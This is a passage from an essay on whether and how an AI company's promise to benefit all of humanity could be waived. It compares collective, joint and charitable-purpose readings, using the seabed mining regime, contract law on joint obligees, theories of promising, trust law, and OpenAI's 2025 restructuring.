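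Collins uses this division to argue that humankind can't have duties. In her view, only something that can make decisions can bear a duty, and groups that are not agents can't make decisions. Her reason for the first premise is that whoever fulfils a duty gains moral worth. Gaining moral worth requires acting from reasons that match the moral justification for the act, and acting from such reasons involves deciding.

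The argument leaves open whether humankind can have claims, since a newborn baby has a claim not to be hurt even though it has no duties. But releasing someone from a promise is a decision. If combinations can't decide anything, humankind can't release an AI company from its promise, even if humankind somehow holds the claim.

Humankind would come close to being a coalition if nearly everyone wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe, knew that the others wanted this too, and was ready to help. But it would have to become a collective to release a company from its promise, because a coalition has no way of making that decision.

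Collins allows that a collective may last only a few minutes, have no formal voting, and even be a dictatorship. A world dictator whose orders everyone carried out might therefore turn humankind into a collective, but few people would accept that the dictator could release anyone from a promise to humanity. Lovett and Riedener help explain why when they argue that the subjects of autocracies have no part in their state's decisions and usually help carry them out only from fear. The subjects' interest in successful group action therefore gives nobody a duty to keep promises to the state. So a body that could waive promises made to humanity would need people's willing participation as well as a working procedure.

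Collins also thinks that talk of humankind's duties, though mistaken, implies that each person may have a duty to respond to what others do in ways that serve the shared goal, and sometimes to help form a collective that can reach it. If humanity's survival matters as much as the infertility example suggests, people may have a duty to help build the first body that could hold AI companies to their word.

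### The seabed that belongs to mankind

The seabed beyond national jurisdiction is one place where international law has given something to humanity as a whole and named a body to look after it. Parts of the deep seabed hold metal-rich nodules that companies hope to mine. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area". Article 137(2), in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, vests all rights in its resources in "mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act".

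The Authority is the International Seabed Authority, through which the states that have joined the Convention organise mining. The article supplies both a holder for the rights and somebody to act for it, which a promise to humanity seems to need. It also lets the Authority manage mankind's property but not give it away. The rights in the resources are "not subject to alienation", although minerals can be sold once somebody has recovered them under the rules.

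Every member state has a seat in the Authority's Assembly, and 36 of them sit on its Council. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) requires both bodies to seek consensus before voting. If that fails, the Assembly decides questions of substance by two thirds of the members present and voting. The Council also needs two thirds, but a majority in any one of its four chambers can block a decision. Three chambers have four members each, one for major consumers of the minerals, one for major investors in seabed mining and one for major exporters of the minerals. The fourth consists of developing states elected to the Council in two other categories. Three of the four major investors can therefore block a proposal that the other 33 Council members support.

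Mining plans are easier to approve. When the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds vote against it, including a majority in every chamber. If 34 members opposed a plan and two big investors supported it, the investors' chamber would be split two to two, and the plan would go through. A plan also goes through if the Council doesn't decide in time, normally 60 days. The Council, acting on mankind's behalf, can therefore let a miner go ahead by staying silent, which wouldn't be enough to release someone from an ordinary promise.

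### How states changed the terms in 1994

These voting rules come from a revision of the 1982 terms. By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough for it to enter into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. The major industrialised states had stayed out because they disliked the mining rules. According to the United Nations' overview of the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, the Secretary-General held 15 rounds of informal consultations from 1990 to 1994 to find terms those states could accept. From 1992 the consultations were open to every delegation, and 75 to 90 delegations attended.

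The original plan gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise, and obliged member states to finance its first mine. The 1994 Agreement cancelled that obligation. It also removed limits on production and the Convention's special terms for transferring technology, so the Enterprise and developing countries would have to seek mining technology on fair commercial terms. Where the Agreement conflicts with the Convention's original mining rules, the Agreement prevails.

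On 28 July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted the Agreement by 121 votes to none, with slightly less than two thirds of its 184 members in favour. Seven states, including Russia, abstained, and 56 did not vote. The UN General Assembly's *Official Records, Forty-eighth Session, 101st Meeting* (1994) show that some states had doubts even though they voted in favour. Iran's representative complained that the Enterprise could no longer do what the idea of a common heritage required, and Cuba's regretted the loss of protection for countries that mine the same minerals on land. Paraguay's representative was more optimistic and expected the new institutions to take decisions "on behalf of all the people of the world".

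The vote alone did not bind any state. Ecuador's representative said that his country was not bound, and Mexico's explained that the Senate, which had approved the Convention, would also have to approve the change. The Agreement set out several ways for a state to consent. States that joined the Convention later would accept the new terms automatically. A state that had already joined could sign under a simplified procedure, and would then be bound after a year unless it objected in writing. Its silence counted as consent only because it had agreed to this by signing.

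The people of the world took part only through their governments. The Authority, which was supposed to act for mankind, had no say in whether mankind should give up a publicly financed mining company, because it did not exist until the Convention entered into force that November.

This may not have been a release at all. The industrialised states that pressed for the change had not ratified the Convention, so they had no duties under it to be released from. Most of the states that had ratified it stood to lose by the change. It looks more like states revising promises they had made to one another for mankind's benefit, which would explain why they thought their own consent was enough. A critic could answer that Article 137(2) gave mankind rights of its own, and that the parties to an agreement shouldn't reduce an outsider's rights without asking. It is unclear, however, whom they would have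 asked.

Friedman (2025), in *Activities in the Area for the benefit of "mankind as a whole"*, argues that the only beneficiaries in the Convention are states, even though it uses the word "mankind". A treaty can't give rights to a state outside it without that state's consent, so Friedman thinks it is even less able to give them to individuals or future generations. Friedman concedes that most scholars who have discussed the question read the word more broadly, and that the Authority's own documents are inconsistent. Some treat member states as humanity's representatives, while others allow that each individual may have an equal claim to the benefits. A moral promise need not follow treaty law, but lawyers are unsure whether any human beings are included even in the clearest legal case of a right held by humanity.

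### Who could speak for humanity

Any candidate to release an AI company from its promise on humanity's behalf should pass three tests. It must be authorised by someone entitled to give it that power. It should be accountable to the people whose claim it would give up. And its scope must cover all of humanity and the subject of the promise. Scope matters more here than on the distributive reading, where each person has a separate claim, because a single claim can't be partly released.

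The UN General Assembly does best on scope, since nearly everyone lives in a member state. Its authorisation is much weaker. It can make recommendations to states, but in 1994 it could not change the mining rules for its own members without their separate consent, so it is hard to see how it could give up a claim belonging to all humanity. Its accountability is also uneven. Liechtenstein and India each cast one vote for the Agreement, and many delegates answer to unelected governments.

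States could instead act together by treaty. They would have better authority, because a government can at least bind its own state. If Lovett and Riedener are right, democracies would also have a stronger claim than autocracies to speak for their people, which is one reason a treaty among all states would not amount to humanity's decision. A treaty among democracies alone would leave out billions of people. Some governments would also have their own interests at stake, because AI companies bring tax revenue and military power to the countries where they are based.

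The gap in scope matters if even one state outside the Convention decides to mine. The United States voted for the 1994 Agreement but is still not a party to the Convention. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, reports that it has begun to license commercial seabed mining under its own law, outside the Authority, while the Authority has not yet adopted its rules for commercial mining. The Council delayed those rules at its July 2026 meeting, as Eco-Business reported in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. Mathlouthi argues that customary law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining. Those duties would limit the damage an outside state may do, but they would not make the Authority that state's representative.

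The founders of a new body could design it to do better by giving it a narrow mandate, requiring it to publish its reasons, and forbidding it to give up protection from catastrophe, much as Article 137(2) forbids alienation. The Seabed Authority's experience suggests that accountability needs particular care. Two mining contractors have brought the first contentious case against it before a special chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), and the case tests the legal limits of its discretion. Friedman doubts that ordinary people have standing to enforce whatever interest they have in the seabed. A body that acts for humanity should be at least as accountable to people as to the companies it deals with.

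Humanity can't authorise the new body, because it has no way of deciding anything until that body exists. Most states began with the same problem. Their founders lacked full authority from the people they claimed to speak for, and the institutions that gained legitimacy did so as people came to accept them and take part in running them. A world body could gain legitimacy in the same way, though this might take decades. An AI company could not speed this up by setting up an assembly and asking it to release the company from its promise, because the company would have chosen who spoke for humanity.

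### A promise waiting for a promisee

The collective reading faces a dilemma if humanity has no representative. Either humanity holds a claim that nobody can waive, so the company can never be released, or humanity can't hold a claim because it can't accept a promise, so the company has promised nothing to anyone.

The first possibility is less strange than it sounds, because humanity would be in much the same position as the person in a coma, who keeps claims that they can't waive. The promise could still lapse or give way to an emergency, and a release might become possible if people created an institution that could speak for them.

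The possibility that the promise is empty is more worrying. A baby usually has a parent who can accept a promise for it, but humanity has no guardian. Liberto's idea that promisees can accept a promise later helps somewhat, since a company's statement could remain open until a suitable body existed to accept it. Until then, though, the statement would be much like an offer, and people can usually withdraw an offer before anyone accepts it. The company could therefore get out of its commitment by announcing its withdrawal, even though this reading seemed to protect humanity's largest interests.

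Defenders can reply that Article 137(2) vested rights in mankind without waiting for mankind to accept them. But the states that wrote the article had also made binding commitments to one another, so each could complain if another ignored it. A company that publishes a mission statement on its own has made no such commitment to anyone. It could do so by signing a binding agreement that gives independent bodies acting for the public the power to enforce its promise. Until it does, a promise to humanity as one body is at best incomplete, and no existing institution can release the company from it.

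## The view that it is owed to all people jointly

People can share a claim without founding an institution. UNIDROIT's *Plurality of Obligees*, part of a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, gives the example of two companies that rent an office together in a foreign capital. The landlord owes them one office. He can't keep the agreement by letting one company in and locking the other out, and neither company has its own half of the rooms. The two companies share this claim without setting up a third company to be the tenant.

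On the joint reading, all people hold an AI company's promise in this way, so "each person" and "one body" are not the only options. Even if humanity can't make decisions as a body, people might share one claim rather than each hold a separate one. And even if safety from a global catastrophe can't be divided among 8.3 billion people, the claim to it might belong to them jointly rather than to humanity as a body.

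Lawyers distinguish a shared claim from a claim that a group holds. Meier (2012), in *Plurality of Creditors*, reports that European lawyers increasingly treat a shared claim as one claim that its holders own in common, much as people co-own a house. In the German tradition, the heirs to an estate hold its claims as a common fund, and no heir can dispose of any part of the fund alone. If the law regards a group as able to hold rights, as it does a commercial partnership, the group is the only creditor. The joint reading treats all people like the heirs, while the collective reading treats humanity like the partnership.

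### Three ways to owe $12 million

Suppose banks A, B and C lend a company $12 million in equal shares. UNIDROIT describes three kinds of claim to repayment that they might have. If their claims are *separate*, which lawyers also call *several*, each bank can claim only its own $4 million. If their claims are *joint and several*, any one bank can claim the full $12 million. Once the company has paid it all to A, A must pass on $4 million each to B and C, but the company owes them nothing more even if A fails to do so. If the claims are *joint*, the banks have to claim together, and the company has to pay them together.

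The distributive reading gives each person a separate claim, and the joint reading gives all people a single claim together. A joint and several claim combines the two, since each person could demand everything the company had promised to humanity. This would be ridiculous for money, because a company that owed everyone $10 could pay $83 billion to one person and leave the rest of the world to ask that person for their share. But it is quite natural for safety, because a villager who demands a sound dam for herself is also demanding one for everyone else in the village.

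Legal systems define "joint" differently. Under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Joint obligations for obligors or obligees* (1984), an obligation is joint if the promisor owes "just one performance intended for the common benefit of different obligees" and none of them is entitled to the whole. This sounds a lot like a promise to benefit all of humanity. But under a neighbouring article, *Divisible and indivisible joint obligation*, each holder can receive only their own portion if the performance is divisible. If it is indivisible, the holders come under the rules for joint and several claims, which Louisiana calls "solidary". So a promise for the common benefit could give people quite different rights depending on whether it concerned something divisible, such as money, or indivisible, such as safety.

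### Cars and tax advice

When a contract doesn't specify which kind of claim it creates, courts often apply a presumption, but the presumption varies. Meier reports that most European systems presume that creditors have separate claims, because a creditor who can collect the whole debt is a danger to the others. American law presumes a joint right, as in the California ruling on a promissory note. UNIDROIT has no presumption, on the grounds that no type of claim dominates in commercial practice. It advises the parties to choose explicitly. If they don't, the answer depends on how the contract is interpreted, and the contract's nature and purpose often matter most.

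In one of UNIDROIT's examples, companies from two countries jointly order a large number of cars. One country needs right-hand-drive cars and the other needs left-hand-drive, so each company has a separate claim to the cars it can use. In another example, a consultant agrees to advise two companies on the tax affairs of their joint venture. The advice concerns a common project and is hard to divide, so each company can demand all of it. UNIDROIT classes the companies' claims to the advice as joint and several, not as strictly joint, so even an indivisible performance doesn't always require the promisees to act together.

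The American Law Institute's first *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, used a similar test. In the text reprinted in *The American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law of Contracts with Annotations* (1934), the promisor's expressed intention comes first. If there is none, people with distinct interests in the performance have several (separate) rights, and people with a joint interest have a joint right. Only material or financial interests count, so people everywhere would have to stand to lose something together, as they would in a catastrophe, and not just feel strongly about humanity's future.

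In the village below the reservoir, the $10 payments resemble the cars and the safe dam resembles the tax advice. So the firm may have given each villager a separate claim to money and all of them a shared claim to safety, even though it promised both in one sentence. The same may be true of an AI company that promised everyone a share of its profits and protection from catastrophe, so a single reading need not cover everything the company said.

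Still, an indivisible performance doesn't prove that people share one claim. The firm could have promised each villager separately to keep the dam safe for everybody, which is the distributive reading of the promise. English common law was reluctant to recognise such promises, but according to the treatise section *Obligees May Not Be Entitled Jointly And Severally*, there is no logical reason why someone could not make a separate promise to A to perform to A, B and C. The indivisible performance is some evidence of a shared claim, but clear wording in the promise could outweigh it.

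### When one holder releases the promisor

At old common law, any one of several joint promisees could release the promisor on behalf of all of them. William Herbert Page's *The Law of Contracts* states the rule and adds that one business partner's release binds the other partners. The first Restatement kept this power. Courts of equity, which could correct harsh results of the common law, would set a release aside if the promisee who gave it had colluded with the promisor to defraud the others.

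The rule is easier to understand in cases of payment. Williston writes that the law treats joint promisees as a unit and implies that each is the others' agent for collecting what the promisor owes. In *M. Annapurnamma vs U. Akkayya And Two Ors* (1912), the Madras High Court held by two to one that one of three people named on a promissory note could accept payment for all three. Justice Sadasiva Ayyar asked how a debtor could pay people who had quarrelled and refused to collect the money together. Chief Justice White dissented because he thought the statute left the question open and equity's presumption should prevail. The other two people named on the note were children, and they lost their claim. Since the adult could have collected the debt for everyone, the time limit for suing had run against them too.

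American courts still protect debtors in this way. In 1978 the US government bought the right to flood about 1,220 acres near a new reservoir in Missouri for $405,000. The land's owners and a couple who were buying it from them all signed the offer to sell. The government paid only the husband from that couple, and he never paid the owners what he owed them. The owners sued the government, but Judge Yannello's *Opinion re: Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (1984) held that the sellers had a joint right and that payment to one was payment to all. The judge relied on section 297 of the second *Restatement of Contracts* (1979) for the presumption of joint rights and on section 299 for the effect of payment.

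The government had handed over the $405,000, and the owners could try to recover what the buyer owed them. But if a joint promisee releases the promisor without getting anything in return, the others have nothing to share. So letting each promisee release the promisor is much riskier than letting each collect, and makes sense only among people who trust one another, such as business partners.

Several modern rules protect the other promisees better. Under UNIDROIT, a release by one joint and several promisee removes only that person's share. If A and B sell a racehorse and A releases the buyer from A's share of the price, B can still claim the remainder. Louisiana's rule, in *Remission by one obligee*, is the same. The Trans-Lex rule goes further, so that one joint creditor's release has no effect on the others.

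The release rules in UNIDROIT deal with joint and several claims, so they don't cover the two companies that rent an office. Meier argues that a person who can't demand an indivisible performance for themselves alone shouldn't be able to give up the whole claim. Similarly, French Business Law's *Article 1320 of the French Civil Code* says that any creditor can demand the whole of an indivisible performance, subject to accounting to the others, but can't alone dispose of the claim or accept money in place of the performance. The Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code* also lets each creditor demand that the debtor perform to all of them together. If no one can give up a strictly joint claim for the others, ending it seems to require all of its holders to act together.

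Now suppose that the 100 villagers share the claim to everything the firm promised, including the $1,000 a year in payments. The effect of 60 releases depends on the rule:

| Rule | The $1,000 a year | The safe dam |
|---|---|---|
| Any one villager can release the firm for all | The firm owes nothing after the first release. | The firm has no duty after the first release. |
| A release removes only the releasing villager's share | The firm owes $400. | The 40 can still demand a safe dam, but it isn't clear how to subtract the other 60 shares. |
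| All must release the firm together | The firm still owes $1,000. | The firm still has its full duty. |

The rule about shares works well for money but badly for the dam. Some legal systems have tried to solve this problem by letting the remaining creditors demand the whole performance if they pay for the shares the others gave up. If maintaining the dam costs the firm $50,000, the 40 would have to pay 60 per cent of that, which is $30,000, or $750 each. Meier calls this kind of rule largely impracticable. It would also make the villagers who wanted the firm to keep its word pay for most of what it had promised them.

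If all 100 villagers must act together to waive the firm's duty to maintain the dam, one refusal keeps the duty in force, as on the distributive reading. But on the joint reading the 60 had no separate claims to give up, so if the firm neglected the dam, it would wrong all 100 villagers, not just the 40. A court might have little sympathy for the 60, since they had said they didn't mind. If it did award compensation, it would usually divide the money among the villagers, because money, unlike the dam, can be divided.

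### Why one person can't release a company for humanity

If any one person could release an AI company from its promise to humanity, the promise would be almost worthless. The company's own chief executive, as a member of humanity, could release it. Humanity's size, which makes unanimous agreement to a release so unlikely, would also make it very likely that at least one person would agree. If each person independently had a one in a billion chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would is about 99.98 per cent.

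The exception for fraud would probably cover the chief executive. Under the first Restatement, a release that defrauds the other promisees doesn't remove their interest in the performance if the promisor gave nothing for the release or had reason to know of the fraud. But the exception wouldn't cover an honest enthusiast who believed that everyone would be better off if the company could do as it liked, because such a person deceives nobody. The objection to their release is that nobody else authorized them to grant it. Business partners choose one another and can agree on what each may do, but a farmer in Peru has never chosen to share a claim with an AI enthusiast in San Francisco.

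A rule like the French one suits humanity much better. Any person could demand that the company keep its promise to everyone, but no one could waive it alone. The company would need everyone's agreement to be released, so the problems of holdouts and infants return in full. Joint holders can reduce these problems by agreeing in advance on someone to act for them, as bondholders do with a trustee. But billions of people who have never made an agreement together can't be presumed to have chosen a representative.

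Humanity also gains and loses members all the time, and the law of joint claims doesn't handle this very well. Under the first Restatement, when a joint promisee dies, the survivors alone hold the claim, and when the last one dies it passes to that person's estate. If this applied to an AI company's promise, eventually only a handful of very old people would hold the claim, and nobody born after the promise would ever have a share. The Indian Contract Act instead lets the representatives of the dead join the survivors, which would at least give some children a share through their parents. A defender of the joint reading would do better to say that each new person joins the claim at birth. But everyone alive at a given time could then release the company from its promise, leaving people born later with no claim to join.

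### Promises as joint commitments

These legal rules apply once someone has made a promise to several people. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to make a promise, and in particular about how far the promisor and promisee make it together. *So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin 2025) compares two theories that give different answers, one by the contemporary philosopher Margaret Gilbert and the other published in 1913 by the German philosopher Adolf Reinach.

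Gilbert explains promises by what she calls *joint commitments*. If you decide on your own to go for a walk, you can change your mind on your own. If Laura says "should we go for a walk?" and Sam says "sure", each has openly expressed readiness to commit, and they are now committed together. Each owes it to the other to act accordingly, and neither can call off the commitment alone unless they had some special understanding about this. On Gilbert's theory, X has made a promise to Y if and only if:

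- X and Y are jointly committed to endorse, as a body, a particular plan;
- they created this commitment by explicit expressions on both sides, in conditions of common knowledge; and
- the plan specifies an action for X.

People can be committed "as a body" without forming an organisation with a constitution, as Laura and Sam are when they agree to go for a walk. "Joint" also differs here from its legal sense, in that a joint claim in law connects the promisees with one another, while a joint commitment connects them with the promisor.

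The theory has the surprising consequence that a promisee may be unable to release the promisor alone. If Joe promises to return Jane's book on Tuesday and she rings to say that he can keep it, Joe might reply that he promised to return it and will do so. Gilbert thinks it is at best unclear that Jane could insist that the promise was over. She also offers a modified version of her theory, in which the parties understand that the promise stands only as long as the promisee wishes. An AI company that asks for release has obviously agreed to end the commitment. But if billions of people were parties to a single joint commitment with the company, all of them would have to agree too, unless they had understood from the beginning that fewer could end it.

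For Reinach, a promise is an act of the promisor. By its nature it creates a duty for the promisor and a claim for the promisee, and he thinks it is pointless to look for a deeper explanation. The promisee can release the promisor without the promisor's consent. Salice and Massin, who side with Reinach against Gilbert, think that if Joe has promised Jane to return a book, Jane can end his duty by herself. Joe may then still return the book, since Jane has not forbidden him to, but he no longer has to.

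To show that a promise has only one author, Salice and Massin imagine a demon who will kill the first person to make a promise. Sam shouts "I promise never to forget you Laura!" If Sam and Laura had made the promise together, the demon would have to kill them both, which seems wrong. Salice and Massin also object that if Laura promises to call Sam, she ought to owe him a call, whereas on Gilbert's theory she seems to owe him only her part in endorsing a plan that she call. Gilbert replied, in correspondence with them, that the two have already made the decision together, so Laura now only has to act on it. That seems a fair answer, and Salice and Massin admit that their objection depends on assumptions about commitments that Gilbert could give up.

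A promise to humanity raises a further problem for Gilbert. She holds that a promisee also takes on a duty, at least not to prevent the promisor from keeping the promise. If Sam accepts Laura's promise to call and then takes his phone off the hook, she can rebuke him. By the same reasoning, anyone who had accepted an AI company's promise to benefit humanity would owe it to the company not to obstruct it. Yet it would be very odd if the company had a complaint against people who campaigned to stop its data centres merely because they had once welcomed its mission statement. Gilbert could answer that the duty rules out only acts that make the promise impossible to keep, and that few campaigns do that.

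### People who never heard the promise

On Gilbert's theory, people who have never heard of an AI company's promise can't be party to it, because they have expressed no readiness to commit to anything and there is no common knowledge between them and the company. Someone who read the company's statement with indifference isn't a party either, because acceptance takes more than acknowledging that one has heard. The company might have a joint commitment with those who openly welcomed its statement, but then only that small part of humanity would be promisees. Everyone else would only be a beneficiary.

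Reinach's theory includes more people because it doesn't require acceptance. In one of Salice and Massin's examples, Laura wants to make herself exercise, so she promises her flatmate Sam that she will go for a run at five. Sam says nothing, but he still has a claim. If he later needs her room for an online meeting at five, he can demand that she go. Some promises do depend on acceptance, as when Laura says that she will call only if Sam agrees. Salice and Massin add that people who don't want a promise can release the promisor, so they don't need a right to refuse it first. This answer is weaker if the promisees share a claim that no one can waive alone. A person who wanted nothing to do with the company would still have a share in its promise, though this is not much of a burden.

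Sam at least heard Laura. Salice and Massin leave open whether a promise has to be heard in order to bind, and they note that the philosopher John Searle requires the promisee to know about it. If Laura had announced her run while alone, it would be hard to believe that Sam had acquired a claim. An AI company's statement is more public, since anyone with an internet connection could find it, but billions of people have not found it and babies could not understand it.

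If people must hear of the promise to have a claim, more people hold the claim as the news spreads. This is especially awkward for the joint reading, because latecomers join a claim that the earlier holders might already have given up. On the distributive reading, each latecomer gets their own claim. A company could exploit the joint reading by asking for release early, when only its friends had heard the promise.

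The law offers a better way to include people who have never heard of the promise. Under the first Restatement, if one party to a contract obtains a promise from the other as a gift to an outsider, the outsider has an enforceable right, even without knowing of the contract or agreeing to it. The Restatement also allows several outsiders to hold such a right jointly. So if a government or a donor had obtained a company's promise on behalf of everyone alive, a shepherd who had never heard of AI could share in the claim. But this requires another party who received the promise, and a company that has only published a statement on its website may have no such party.

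## The view that it is a public purpose, owed to no particular promisee

The people who run a charity have to pursue its purpose, even if they never promised anyone in particular that they would. *How far does the rule in Saunders v Vautier apply* (Wilde, 2023) describes a will that left money to build almshouses for the aged poor of Scarborough. The trustees couldn't have spent the money on a bandstand instead, but no poor person in Scarborough could have demanded a room from them or released them from their duty to build the almshouses.

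On the purpose reading, "benefit all of humanity" works like the almshouse clause. Everyone on Earth is a possible beneficiary, but nobody is a promisee. This avoids several problems with the other readings. Nobody has to accept anything, so babies and people who have never heard of AI can be beneficiaries. The purpose also covers people born later, just as the almshouses are for people who will be old and poor later. And humanity doesn't need a way to make decisions.

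This applies literally to OpenAI, which its founders set up as a nonprofit in 2015. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

### Where the duty would come from

A promise with no promisee isn't a promise in the ordinary sense, so a defender of this view needs another source for the duty. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, imagines a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a library threatened with closure. She can deduct her costs, but she can't keep the rest or spend it on something else, because people gave it for the library. Her duty comes from accepting their money. If she had announced the ride and nobody had given her anything, she could probably have changed her mind.

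A sceptic will say that a company that publishes a mission statement has usually told people its aim without promising them anything. Latsonas compares OpenAI to Ben, a vegan who lectures his friends for years about how eating meat endangers humanity and then orders a steak. His friends may think less of him, but he never owed them a vegan diet. OpenAI has said it has a fiduciary duty to humanity, meaning a duty to act loyally for humanity's benefit, but Latsonas doubts that so broad a duty could constrain anyone. This is a serious worry because a company can argue that almost any product benefits humanity somehow.

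The best reply is that OpenAI went further than Ben. The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) collects examples. OpenAI called itself committed to its mission "legally and personally", and its investors and employees signed agreements that put its charter ahead of their own financial stakes. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2018 that it had published the charter so the public would hold it accountable. Some employees presumably took their jobs because of the mission, and donors who believed in it gave $130.5 million, whereas nobody gave Ben money to stay vegan. A broad duty can also be vague at the edges and still rule some things out, just as the cyclist plainly can't buy herself a car even though it isn't always clear what is good for a library.

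This reply is much stronger for OpenAI than for a company that has never taken donations. It also supports complaints from donors and employees, who gave something up, better than complaints from the public, because most people have done nothing differently because of an AI company's mission statement. A government that held back from regulating a company because it trusted the company's word would be a better example of public reliance, and its citizens might have a complaint.

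### Trusts for people and trusts for purposes

In the law of trusts, much depends on whether a duty serves particular people or a purpose. Trustees hold property for the benefit of someone else or for a cause. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a will had left East India Company stock on trust for a child, with the income to build up until he was 25. When he turned 21, then the age of majority, he asked for the whole fund, and the court let him have it.

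Later judges extended the rule beyond questions of timing. In a case from 1860, a man left £1,000 towards printing his manuscripts, so that the profits would help his grandson through college. The grandson preferred to have the money itself, and the court allowed it. Under the modern rule, as Wilde summarises it, the beneficiaries of a private trust can end it if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to the whole benefit, and agree unanimously. Since 1958 English courts have also been able to approve changes to a trust on behalf of children.

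A charitable trust has no such group of beneficiaries. The aged poor of Scarborough are an indefinite and changing class, and those alive today aren't entitled to the whole benefit. In England the Attorney General, a public officer, enforces the trust. Courts have repeatedly said that property given outright to charity stays in charitable use permanently. If the original purpose no longer works, a legal procedure called *cy-près* ("as near as possible") can redirect the money to another charitable purpose. Its limits are strict, and in 1859 a judge remarked that courts had felt bound to carry out charities "of the most useless description".

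Part of the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* applies to charities. A charity that is due to receive money later can sometimes claim it now, and it can agree with a trust's other beneficiaries to change how much it will get. Wilde argues that nobody can use the rule to replace one charitable purpose with another. If the Attorney General could, a left-wing one might strip "elitist" charities of their funds to pay for social justice, or a right-wing one might use the funds of "woke" charities to pay off the national debt.

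In a 1936 case, the Attorney General's lawyers argued that "charity" was itself a single beneficiary, which could claim a fund early just as an adult heir could. The judge called this an interesting theory but declined to adopt it. Wilde thinks the Attorney General probably should have the power to speed up a payment, but that power is much narrower than an owner's freedom to do what it likes with the money. Treating charity as an owner would have turned the purpose reading into something like the collective reading, with the Attorney General speaking for the one body.

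Votes matter less on this reading than on any other. If a private trust has 100 adult beneficiaries, all 100 together can end it, but 60 of them can't. If the trust is charitable, the people it currently helps can't end it even by a unanimous vote. By analogy, an AI company with a duty to pursue a public purpose would still have that duty if all 8.3 billion people voted to release it, but a proper legal procedure could change the purpose even if most people objected.

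### The village hall and the reservoir

Real villages sometimes vote on charitable property. In 1953 the Church of England transferred a tithe barn to the English village of Bishop's Cleeve for use as a village hall. According to a plain-English version of Bishop's Cleeve Village Hall's *Trust Deed* (2025), if the management committee thinks the barn is no longer viable as a hall, a majority at a meeting of adult inhabitants can agree to sell it. The vote has this effect only because the deed provides for it. The charity regulator must also consent. The proceeds must go towards another hall or some other charitable benefit to the village, so the inhabitants can't vote to share the money among themselves.

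Many halls don't give inhabitants even this much power. The *Guidance Notes on CIO Constitution*, which accompany a newer model constitution for village halls, explain that the model omits the inhabitants' right to vote on selling land because the regulator doesn't allow it. The Charity Commission's *Village halls* tells committees that want to change a hall's purposes to consider whether they have consulted its users and the local public, but the change takes effect only with the Commission's authority, so the villagers' views inform the decision without settling it.

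Local residents can help enforce a charity's purpose. The public paid for Victoria Hall in Ealing, west London, and in 1893 it became a charitable trust. The local council, its only trustee, later forgot that the trust existed and proposed to sell the hall to a hotel developer. Mills & Reeve's *Victory for community group preventing the sale of Ealing Victoria Hall* reports that a community group took the matter to a tribunal and won. The residents who brought the case could argue that the council was misusing the hall even though they didn't own it.

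Suppose the reservoir firm's promise created a public purpose of keeping the village safe and supporting its residents. The 60 votes would not release the firm from any of its obligations, and neither would 100. It would still have to maintain the dam and provide $1,000 a year. A villager who refused a $10 cheque would only be declining a benefit, and the firm would probably have to put the money to some similar use. The vote could still influence how the firm carries out the purpose. If 60 villagers preferred a bus service to $10 each, that would be a good reason for whoever supervises the firm to approve the switch.

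This verdict is more convincing for the dam than for the money. A safe dam protects visitors and future residents as well as the 100 people who live there now, so it is a plausible public purpose. An annual payment of $10 to each of 100 identifiable people looks much more like a private arrangement, and it seems meddlesome to tell one of them that they can't let the firm keep their $10.

### The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring

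In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a for-profit subsidiary under its control and capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed giving control of the business to a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would hold shares in the company and run projects in health care, education and science.

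*Not for Private Gain*, whose signatories included law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop this plan. It calls the public the nonprofit's beneficiaries and says the directors owe them a special duty, which may suggest that each person holds a claim. But it relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision that describes a duty to advance a charity's goals and protect its assets, and makes the Attorney General responsible for protecting the beneficiaries' interests.

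The letter's main argument is also about the purpose. It argues that no amount of money would let the nonprofit pursue its mission as effectively as keeping control would. It compares the plan to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. If this argument is right, it holds even if most people would prefer the other causes.

A separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's Attorney General. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the coalition of serious misconceptions about OpenAI's "charitable focus".

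In October 2025, after negotiating with both attorneys general, OpenAI completed a revised restructuring. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation, appoints its directors and shares its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's Attorney General as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The Attorney General is elected by a state of only about a million people. But representing beneficiaries in this sense means protecting a charity's purpose on their behalf, and someone can do that without having the power to give the purpose up.

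The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI is less clear about who is owed the duty. It states that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, to its mission and to its "public beneficiaries". A duty to a mission fits the purpose reading, but a duty to beneficiaries could fit any of the other three. The memorandum leaves that question to Delaware law.

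The memorandum is itself a promise with an obvious promisee, because the Attorney General signed it on behalf of the people of California. He and OpenAI can end it by written agreement. A statement on a website has no such outside party, but Californians are only about one in 200 of the world's people, and the memorandum's terms apply only to those who signed it. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, and the nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees. This approval requirement lasts only while the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares, which its board could give up, and the public has no vote at any stage.

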